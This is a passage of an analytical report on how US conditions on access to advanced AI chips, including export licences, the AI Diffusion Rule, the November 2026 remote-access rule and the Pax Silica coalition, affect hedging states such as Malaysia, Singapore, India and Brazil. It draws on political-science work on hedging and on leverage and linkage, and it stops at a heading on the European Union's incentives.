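# Whether conditional access to AI chips draws hedging states into AI coalitions or pushes them away

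## Hedging states, AI chips and the coalitions on offer

The United States controls most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of those chips to China, and it increasingly expects other countries to keep the chips, and the computing power they provide, away from Chinese companies. Many countries that want the chips also trade heavily with China and avoid choosing between the two powers. Political scientists call them hedging states. American conditions on access to chips might draw these states into coalitions led by Washington or push them to look for computing power elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, India, Vietnam, Indonesia and Brazil have all had to decide how to respond.

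Events in November 2026 show why the outcome is hard to predict. On 15 November, Singapore and nine other governments signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They signed it at a retreat of Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States had launched eleven months earlier. In a press release of the same date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced a new rule on AI chips. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. But the rule also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for US licences for the most advanced chips. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*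 (2026) gave the reason as diversion, the movement of chips to buyers or places that US law does not allow. The requirement applies to Singapore although it had joined the coalition, and to Malaysia although it had introduced its own permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025.

### Chips, data centres and licences

Training an AI model consists largely of repeatedly multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few of these operations at a time. An AI chip handles many thousands at once and is paired with very fast memory that keeps it supplied with data. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them.

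Large AI models need many chips, so companies mount them in servers and wire thousands together in a data centre, a building with a heavy supply of electricity and cooling. Cloud companies rent out this computing power, or compute, by the hour to customers who may be in another country. Through this remote access, a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without bringing any into China. A country can also host a great deal of compute while its own researchers and firms use very little of it.

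US regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold for control at 4,800, with a lower one for chips with high performance for their area. Regulators can also limit a whole data centre by adding up the TPP of its chips.

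An H100 made in Taiwan is still subject to American law. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad if the maker used specified American technology or software, or made them in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Chip designers rely on American design software, and advanced chip factories, including TSMC's, rely on American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. An AI chip above the threshold is therefore subject to US law when it leaves Taiwan for Malaysia, and remains so when a Malaysian owner resells it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same reasoning to chipmaking equipment. The version for AI chips applies worldwide, and the November rule kept that reach, as the law firm Morrison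 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. The seller applies to BIS and names the chips, the buyer, the final user and the purpose. BIS consults other departments and then approves the sale, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as requiring the data centre to keep certain security measures or report on its customers. Licensing covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country.

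A licence requirement makes a sale wait for an American official, who can ask for something before approving it. This is not an embargo, and BIS may approve most of the applications it receives, but the delay and uncertainty still hurt a company that is trying to finance a building. In the five countries on the November list, the requirement does not apply to qualifying buyers with US headquarters, as Morrison Foerster notes, so most of the burden falls on local companies and those from third countries.

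### What it means to hedge

In the older literature on alliances, a weaker state had two main ways to deal with a powerful one. It could balance against the powerful state by building up its own arms or finding allies, or bandwagon by siding with that state for safety or profit. It could also declare itself neutral.

In *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), the Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik argued that Malaysia and Singapore responded to the rise of China by hedging, which Kuik described as pursuing several policies meant to counteract one another when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. Some of these policies, such as trade, investment, regular diplomacy and a measure of deference, bring returns if relations with a great power go well. Others, such as modest military cooperation with a rival power or efforts to keep any one power from dominating the region, limit the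 damage if relations sour. In 2005, Evelyn Goh, another scholar of Southeast Asia, had put more emphasis on how hedging states avoid choosing, by cultivating a middle position so that they need not side with one power at the obvious expense of the other.

Hedging differs from neutrality because a hedging state works with both sides instead of abstaining. Singapore, for example, lets US Navy ships use its Changi base, and China is its largest trading partner in goods. Hedging also differs from balancing and bandwagoning because the state holds something back from each power and can still change course.

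Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015) that this definition is too wide, because if trading with one power while cooperating militarily with another counts as hedging, almost every state in Asia hedges and the term explains nothing. They would reserve the term for states that leave their security alignment ambiguous and give something up by doing so. By that test, South Korea does not hedge, however much it sells to China, because it is a treaty ally of the United States.

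The objection is strong in the case of chips. A government that lets its companies buy from both Nvidia and China's Huawei may only be letting them shop around. The purchase looks like hedging if the government wants the second supplier as insurance against losing the first, and will accept worse chips or American displeasure to have it. Trade figures alone are not enough to tell whether a government is hedging or its companies are shopping around.

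In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) applies the idea to AI by studying South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with their own technical capacity and room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. Tran reasons that no government yet knows whose technology or rules will prevail, or which alignment will secure chips, talent and markets in the long run. Delay therefore has value, because an early commitment could tie a country to the wrong system and cause losses it cannot recover. Tran also describes selective alignment, in which a state sides with one power on some matters only, and a form of mediation in which a trusted state translates between rival sets of rules. The argument is based on three fairly strong states, one of them an American ally. Vietnam and Indonesia have the same reasons to wait but less expertise to offer as go-betweens,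 so they may not be able to play the same part.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the main coalition the United States offers these states. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding text in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). They agreed to work together on secure technology supply chains, from minerals and energy through chip manufacturing to data centres. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian signatory in a group made up largely of close American allies, which Ang called an AI "inner circle" in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (2025). Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, took part without signing, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more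 than a quarry to Pax Silica*.

India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced a signature on behalf of the EU on 25 June. In the same week, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the initiative, expected Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama to sign, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and several European states. Neither article named Malaysia, Vietnam, Indonesia or Brazil.

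Press reports from that summer give two different totals because two texts were in circulation, and only signatories to the Pax Silica Declaration count as members. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists, as of August, 25 signatories to the Declaration and 35 countries that had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement.

Signing the Declaration creates no legal duty. Two days after the launch, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called it non-binding and described it as a reflection of shared commitments (MDDI, 2025). According to the Lowy Institute piece, the initiative is clear about its purpose but vague about how anyone would carry it out. This is part of the attraction for a hedging state, which can sign without giving up its dealings with China, so a signature is weak evidence that a state has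 changed sides. The text also does not oblige the United States to sell chips to anyone.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is more demanding. Its ten signatories, including Singapore and India, agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, called for stronger enforcement of the national policies that protect them, and proposed five working groups, Times of Oman reported. Fewer than half of the coalition's members have signed it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), how the signatories will carry out these measures remains an open question.

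Most of the benefits promised to members have yet to arrive. Konark Bhandari, a fellow at the research institute Carnegie India, sees the coalition as part of an American effort to spread American AI technology and contain China's. Partners that Washington trusts are to have access to the full range of that technology, and Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, noted in March that no licensing requirements came attached. Under the November rule, however, membership gives no exemption from licensing. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times searched for records but could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department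 had spent. A further project, worth up to $50 million, would use AI to verify cargo, beginning in Panama, but by mid-November the outlet had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the contract. Members do gain a seat in the working groups, early contact with American officials and investors, and perhaps some goodwill when a licence application comes up, though that goodwill is hard to observe from outside.

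Pax Silica is a supply-chain coalition, not a safety agreement. The vocabulary can mislead, because the US government now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", and one proposed working group deals with "SI security and resilience". Security here means protecting chips, know-how, ports, networks and power supplies from theft, disruption and hostile control. It does not cover limits on what AI developers may build or tests that a model must pass before release. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that signatories of the June statement committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict rules for AI. A government's decision to join or stay out is neither an acceptance nor a rejection of AI safety commitments.

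### Four responses

When a hedging state meets American conditions, it can respond in at least four ways, and commentators often take one for another.

*Adoption* means passing the kind of rule Washington wants, as Malaysia did with its permits. *Enforcement* means applying the law to people and shipments, as Singapore did in February 2025 when prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers suspected of containing Nvidia chips. *Membership* means joining a coalition, as India did when it signed the Pax Silica Declaration. *Diversification* means investing in alternatives so that a refusal from Washington would hurt less. India's state support for domestic chip firms is one example, and buying Chinese chips would be another.

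None of these implies the others. A government can pass a permit rule and never inspect a warehouse. It can also prosecute smugglers under an ordinary fraud statute without a special chip rule, as Singapore's prosecutors did.

One state can show several of the responses at once, partly because different people are responsible for them. A trade ministry drafts the permit rule, customs officers and prosecutors apply it, diplomats sign the declaration, and an industry ministry or a private company pays for the alternative. They work to different timetables and answer to different audiences. The mix can also be strategic. By Kuik's definition, a hedging state wants policies that offset each other, so it may sign an American declaration to improve its access to chips and also pay for domestic ones in case that access fails. Bhandari expects this of India, which he thinks will keep guarding against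 a crippling dependence on the United States for critical technology. We therefore can't infer that Pax Silica has failed when a member diversifies, or that a non-member is about to join when it chooses adoption.

Singapore and India joined Pax Silica months before the November 2026 rule, so the rule cannot have caused them to join, though earlier controls or the expectation of new ones may have. The six states are also hard to compare. Only one of the two members faces the new licence requirement, while all four non-members face a requirement of some kind, so the group has no state that stayed outside the coalition and kept licence-free access.

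Vietnam's position dates back further than that of the five countries on the November list. The October 2023 controls applied to Country Group D:1, a US list of states that raise national-security concerns, which then included Vietnam. The November rule restored the requirement for the whole group. India is not one of the five, but under a separate part of the rule, sellers there, as everywhere, need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

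| State | Pax Silica | US licence status for advanced AI chips | Main stake in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Not among the signatories named in June 2026 | Required since 19 November 2026 | Hosts data centres; packages and tests chips |
| Singapore | Founding signatory, December 2025 | Required since 19 November 2026 | Trading and cloud hub; manufactures chips |
| India | Signed February 2026 | No country-wide requirement in the November 2026 rule | Large buyer of compute; designs chips and wants factories |
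| Vietnam | Not among the signatories named in June 2026 | Required for Country Group D:1, which included Vietnam in October 2023 | Assembles and tests chips; wants data centres |
| Indonesia | Not among the signatories named in June 2026 | Required since 19 November 2026 | Growing data-centre market; supplies minerals |
| Brazil | Not among the signatories named in June 2026 | Required since 19 November 2026 | Seeks data centres for its renewable power; holds rare earths |

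## What the United States asks and offers in exchange for chips

Washington has changed its terms for Malaysian and Brazilian companies buying advanced AI chips three times since January 2025. The Biden administration planned a quota for most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the plan before companies had to comply with it, and for eighteen months most buyers in those countries could order chips without a licence. Washington began requiring licences again in November 2026. Most of the terms apply to companies that sell, own or rent out chips. Only a government can meet the rest, and those are the most directly relevant to whether a hedging state moves closer to the United States.

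### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before President Biden left office. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers and places that BIS trusted. BIS hoped to keep the most sensitive training in countries it considered safe by controlling where companies could build very large clusters, while allowing smaller sales elsewhere.

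The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and eighteen partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. Companies from these countries could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China. The existing strict controls on them stayed in place. The middle tier contained all other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, Vietnam, Indonesia and Brazil.

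BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. The government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country's firms had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies. A hedging state could meet the first by passing and enforcing a law. The second is harder for it to meet because it is much closer to a test of alignment, and hedging states try to avoid choosing a side.

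For each middle-tier country, BIS capped the chips that buyers could install under ordinary licences from 2025 through 2027 at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. BIS would presume approval for applications below the cap and refuse them once the country had reached it. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if the seller notified BIS.

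If a government assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests, BIS could as much as double the country's cap, to around 100,000 H100s. A company could start this process, because an applicant that wanted more chips than the cap allowed was to give BIS the names of officials in its government who could discuss assurances with American officials.

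Companies that BIS had approved in advance as "validated end users" could obtain many more chips. Companies from the top tier could seek a universal version of this approval, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. A company with universal approval could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

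The national version was for operators from the middle tier. An approved operator could install up to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in a given country at the start of 2025, with the limit rising in steps to 5.064 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep each operator's cluster roughly a year behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. The allowance did not count against the country cap, and several operators could each hold one in the same country. A single approved Malaysian company could therefore have installed more than six times Malaysia's entire default quota.

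But an operator could get national approval only if its government had an arrangement with the US government, and could lose that approval if either side ended the arrangement. This was the most explicit exchange that Washington has written into its chip rules. By signing, a government would have allowed its own companies to seek approval for hundreds of thousands of chips. A government that preferred not to sign could still have hosted American cloud companies, within their 7 percent limit, and its researchers and firms could have rented this foreign-owned computing power.

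### What it means to secure chips

American officials often call for "secure" or "trusted" data centres. The Diffusion Rule's conditions for approved operators specify what that means, although BIS never enforced them.

Some conditions required operators to keep servers in windowless rooms and to have either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response. Their computer security had to match the strictest level that the US government requires of civilian cloud providers, and an assessor accredited by the American programme had to certify this every year. Shipments needed a documented chain of custody. Operators had to vet staff and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. Former employees of Chinese companies could have access after further checks. The vetting would have taken some work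 in Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese technology companies employ many engineers.

Other conditions required the operator to send BIS a count of the chips at each facility twice a year, including any that had failed, gone missing or been resold. The operator had to keep records for five years and open them to audit. Applicants for national approval also had to list their current and potential customers, the starting point for customer screening.

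One condition would have affected hedging directly. A data-centre operator had to show that it, its parent and its subsidiaries no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies. It therefore could not buy from Nvidia under the scheme and keep Huawei as a second supplier of such chips. Its government could still have hedged by encouraging one operator to buy American chips and another to buy Chinese ones.

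Finally, applicants for national approval had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring ping times, the time a signal takes to reach a server and return. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the round trip is at most 400 kilometres and the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler could delay it further but not speed it up.

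The method has gaps. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key, or another machine near the server could answer in its place. And a ping shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A company in Shenzhen could rent an H100 in Johor over the internet, and the chip would pass every location check.

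The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, is the main attempt in Congress to make location verification compulsory. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a location-verification mechanism on controlled chips before export. It also required exporters to tell BIS when they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. Those duties would fall on the companies that make and sell chips, chiefly Nvidia. Foreign governments would not have to sign anything, although some might object to an American agency tracking equipment on their territory.

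### Sales without quotas, May 2025 to November 2026

BIS announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The decision came amid protests from the industry and American partners, according to Morrison Foerster. Because BIS never applied the quotas, nobody can tell how many middle-tier governments would have signed security arrangements to raise their quotas. Their response would have been the clearest test of whether offering more chips can win commitments from hedging states.

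The Trump administration turned to promoting exports. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for particular foreign markets. A package combines chips and data-centre equipment with cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications. The government can support the proposals it selects with loans, guarantees, feasibility studies and diplomatic help, but the companies must still comply with export controls, including any licence requirements. The programme offers a foreign government easier financing and a single supplier for a whole system. The administration hopes that countries which build on American technology will stay with it. The order does not require the buyer's government to make security commitments in return.

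Officials considered asking for such commitments again. Press reports in March 2026 described a draft rule that would have made the largest chip orders depend on promises from the buyer's government, including promises about security and about investment in the United States. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the same month.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a narrow route for sales of certain chips to China itself. Its conditions all apply to companies. The buyer has to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant has to list remote users connected to China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The same rule kept a presumption of denial for buyers headquartered in China but located elsewhere (BIS, 2026). A Chinese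 company could therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for some chips in China than in Malaysia.

Many exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence for such a buyer in Malaysia. In November 2023, BIS had introduced a licence requirement for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company was located. The Diffusion Rule then moved the requirement for the most advanced chips into its new worldwide licensing provision. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

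On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that its enforcement pause covered only sales that did not involve these Chinese-owned buyers (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) concluded that exporters cannot rely on a buyer's address in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates and have to find out who ultimately owns the buyer. Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to check ownership across their whole customer base.

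The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that acquire chips. It did not stop a Malaysian company from buying chips without a licence and renting them to a Chinese company. BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with new controls. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which allowed the government to act without first asking for public comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau also disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the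 rule and directed its release. A government that wants the rule changed may therefore have to persuade them as well as the bureau, which issues the licences.

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil covers chips transferred within those countries as well as chips sent to them. The exemption for US-headquartered buyers includes the local subsidiaries of American companies, but it applies only if the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires the company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips to report it.

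Suppose three companies each want 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor. An American cloud company can take delivery without a licence if the seller files the report. A Malaysian operator has to wait while its supplier applies for a licence. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company was already subject to the 2023 requirement and should expect a refusal. Malaysia might end up with the same number of chips if the American company built all three data centres, but Malaysians would own none of them.

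This gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in all five countries. It also has a security rationale, since US authorities can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But the easiest way for a host government to get more computing power is now to rely more on American firms, which a hedging state has reason to be wary of.

The November rule also affects countries that want to design their own chips. American rules presume that any advanced logic chip made by a manufacturer such as TSMC is a controlled data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to BIS, the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A start-up in Penang or São Paulo may therefore find it harder to have even an advanced chip that isn't meant for data centres made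 abroad. The rule thus increases a hedging state's exposure to American controls and makes it harder to reduce that exposure by designing its own chips.

### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

Export controls were written for goods that cross borders. In 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data centre could therefore lawfully rent chips to a customer in a country where it could not have shipped them.

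The November rule narrows this freedom by controlling the chips instead of the rental. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check who their customers are and whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers, directly or indirectly. It will consider licence applications case by case.

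"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Dividing by the H100's figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is 95 servers of the usual eight-chip type, which would fit in one room of a large data centre. The threshold is fixed in TPP, so it takes fewer chips to reach as chips improve. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP per chip, it takes roughly 330.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI developers. The Diffusion Rule treated models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as the most advanced. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a fairly typical rate in training, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. Yet DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 that has slower connections between chips.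 A cluster at the threshold could supply that many hours in about five months. BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, and a few hundred chips can be useful for that. The threshold is less than half the quantity that the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier buyer receive each year without a licence.

According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies across "linked data centers", facilities whose networks let them share resources and balance work as a single system, so operators can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between them. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Batam, Indonesia. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence. Companies with many sites may have to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.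 The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up TPP across sites to be among the main subjects of industry comment.

The control also applies after a chip is sold. An operator might buy chips to serve Malaysian banks and two years later rent them to a Chinese AI company. If the new use exceeds the threshold, the operator needs a licence, as would a later owner who used the chips the same way. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the control, because the rule drops the usual allowance for foreign products with little American content.

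Data centres that were already supplying more than 12 million TPP to these customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they risk restrictions on future exports to them. The wording requires operators to obtain the licence by then, so a pending application might not protect them. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also made contestable assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements. Some operators could therefore face questions about business they had good reason to think was lawful.

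BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that selects products on a shopping site or videos on a social network, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption covers a large part of what Chinese internet companies do abroad. It also makes customer screening harder, since the same chips can rank videos or train a language model. An operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is, but many cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers run.

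### Terms for companies and terms for governments

The table sorts the main terms by who must meet them. Many of the most detailed terms come from the Diffusion Rule and never applied in practice.

| Term | Where it comes from | Who has to meet it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a licence | November 2026 rule | The company exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips | Yes |
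| Report sales to US-headquartered buyers in the five countries | November 2026 rule | The company exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips | Yes |
| Screen customers and their owners | May 2026 guidance; November 2026 rule | Exporters, data centres and chip factories | Yes |
| Keep Chinese customers below 12 million TPP or obtain a licence | November 2026 rule | Suppliers and data-centre operators | Yes |
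| Guard the site, vet staff, count chips and verify their location | AI Diffusion Rule | Approved operators | No |
| Stop depending on advanced Chinese chips and network equipment | AI Diffusion Rule | Approved operators | No |
| Give security assurances in return for up to twice the quota | AI Diffusion Rule | Governments | No |
| Sign an arrangement so that national operators can qualify | AI Diffusion Rule | Governments | No |
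| Avoid tolerating evasion | November 2026 rule | Governments | Yes, as a warning |

An individual licence may still impose some of the security conditions on a Malaysian operator, but these would be terms between BIS and the company. A host government can help the company comply, for example by allowing American inspectors to visit, without being a party to those terms.

The warning in the last row applies to every country, including India and Vietnam. The Commerce Department will monitor for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule, and says it could respond by restricting imports from the country, imposing new licence requirements on chips, or downgrading the country's standing in the export-control system. It could also temporarily bar exports to the foreign companies and people involved, or put them on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American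 goods. A country that sells furniture, clothing or electronics to the United States could lose more from import restrictions than from any shortage of chips.

Toleration is harder to define. A government that ignores the smuggling of servers through its ports would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether BIS would also count a government that has no law against renting computing power to Chinese companies and sees no reason to pass one. The rental may be legal where it takes place, and the operator is responsible for obtaining an American licence. If Washington treats such a government as tolerating evasion, the warning pressures other states to adopt the American restriction as their own law. A narrower reading would require only that they cooperate when American investigators ask for help.

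Governments also have little guidance on how to avoid the licence requirement or have it lifted. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. In its summary of the rule, BIS says it listed the present five because of the risk of diversion, but it does not explain how it measured that risk or what a government would have to do to have its country removed. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier government at least knew that security assurances could double its quota and that an arrangement with Washington could qualify its companies for more. Under the November rule, a company can win approval for its own shipment while its country stays on the list. The government can submit comments by 19 January or raise the matter directly with Washington, in talks where chips are one issue alongside tariffs, minerals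 and defence.

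## When outside pressure makes a state comply

A government on the November list has to guess what would satisfy Washington, and whether doing so would bring the country more chips. Political scientists have studied such decisions since the 1990s, mostly when Western governments wanted other states to hold fair elections, protect minorities or adopt European law. Those reforms usually required much larger changes than a permit rule for chips, but the research helps to explain why some governments comply and others don't under the same pressure.

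### Leverage and linkage

When the Cold War ended, many authoritarian governments began to hold multiparty elections without becoming democratic. Opposition parties could campaign and sometimes win, but governments used their control of courts, broadcasters and public money to gain an unfair advantage. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way called these regimes "competitive authoritarian". In their conference paper *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2006), they followed all 35 countries that fitted the description in the early 1990s and tried to explain why some became democracies. Fourteen of the countries were in Africa and three in Asia, with the rest spread evenly across the Americas, Central Europe and the former Soviet Union. Of the six hedging states, only Malaysia was among the 35.

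Levitsky and Way define leverage as a target government's vulnerability to outside pressure for democracy. A small state that depends on aid is highly vulnerable, while China, India and Russia can deter or absorb most punishment. Leverage also falls when Western governments want something else from the country, such as oil from Saudi Arabia, or when a rival patron, or "black knight", makes up for what the West withholds. Russia did this for Belarus, and France did it for Cameroon and Gabon.

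Linkage is the density of a country's ties to the United States, the EU and the international institutions they lead. It includes trade and investment, alliances, Western-educated officials and professionals, migration and tourism, the flow of news, and local groups with partners abroad.

Suppose a government jails an opposition leader. If linkage is high, foreign journalists and human-rights groups report the arrest, and Western governments are likely to react. Many people at home, including business owners and officials, have something to lose if the country becomes isolated, so they turn against the government. A new government would face the same constraints, which makes it more likely to rule democratically. If linkage is low, fewer outsiders notice the arrest, and few people at home lose anything as a result.

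By 2007, fourteen of the 35 countries had become democracies. In eleven, the authoritarian government had fallen but its successors ruled in much the same way. Ten remained stable and authoritarian, including Malaysia, where the ruling party had 16,500 local branches. The theory correctly predicted the outcome in 27 cases. Levitsky and Way assigned the scores themselves, so the test is not fully independent, although they report that changes to the scoring made little difference to the total. Levitsky and Way (2010) extended the study to 2008 in a book, also called *Competitive Authoritarianism*, and again found that democracy followed where ties to the West were extensive.

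Leverage did much less by itself. Levitsky and Way's *International Linkage and Democratization* concludes that diplomatic pressure and conditions on aid were rarely enough to make an authoritarian state democratic. Western governments applied pressure inconsistently, and often relaxed it once a country had held an election, even an unfair one. They could verify that a vote had taken place much more easily than they could monitor whether the police left the opposition alone. The 2006 paper cites a study by Gordon Crawford in which conditions on aid contributed significantly to democratisation in only two of 29 cases. Mexico and Taiwan, which had dense ties to the West and strong opposition parties, became democracies even though the West had little leverage over them.

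The cases also show that a black knight can fail to fully support its client. In Belarus's 1994 election, Russia divided its support between the incumbent and Alyaksandr Lukashenka, and the incumbent lost.

Jakob Tolstrup objected in *External Influence and Democratization* (2014) that the theory neglects politicians' choices. He used evidence from Ukraine and Belarus to argue that "gatekeeper elites" can strengthen or weaken a country's ties to an outside power. In a reply with the same main title, Levitsky and Way (2014) accepted that leaders have some influence but thought it mattered much less where linkage was very high or very low. The objection has more force for hedging states, which fall between those extremes and whose governments deliberately manage their ties to both powers.

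### What carries over to chips

Levitsky and Way were explaining democratisation, through which a ruler can lose power and sometimes freedom. A permit rule for AI chips seldom threatens anyone's hold on office. Leverage that failed to produce fair elections may therefore be enough to produce a chip rule, so their doubts about outside pressure apply only partly here.

The same sources of leverage apply to AI chips. A country with a large market or a strong state can resist pressure more easily, and Levitsky and Way (2020) later named nuclear weapons, oil and vast domestic markets as the usual reasons a state could withstand Western pressure. India has two of these, nuclear weapons and a vast market. Washington's other aims can also reduce its leverage, for instance if it wants a country's minerals or wants that country to buy more American technology. China is the obvious black knight, a rival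 power whose support helps a state resist Western pressure, since it could supply chips of its own.

Their account of monitoring also applies to chip access. American officials can read a new regulation the day a government publishes it, much as foreign observers can see whether a country has held an election, but they can't easily see whether customs officers open crates or whether data centre operators know who owns the companies they rent to. Pressure should therefore be better at getting rules passed than at getting them applied.

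Linkage is harder to apply to chip controls, because Levitsky and Way measured only ties to the West. A hedging state has dense ties to both the West and China, often within the same company. A data-centre operator in Johor may buy American chips with a loan from a Western bank and rent them to a Chinese tenant. The operator would lose from American restrictions and also from a rule that drives the tenant away, so it is unclear which way it would push its government. Chip violations also get less publicity than the arrest of an opposition leader, since a false label on a server usually doesn't make the news. The ties that matter most for chip controls are probably narrow ones, such as cooperation between customs services or suppliers that share their shipping records.

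### The European Union's incentives

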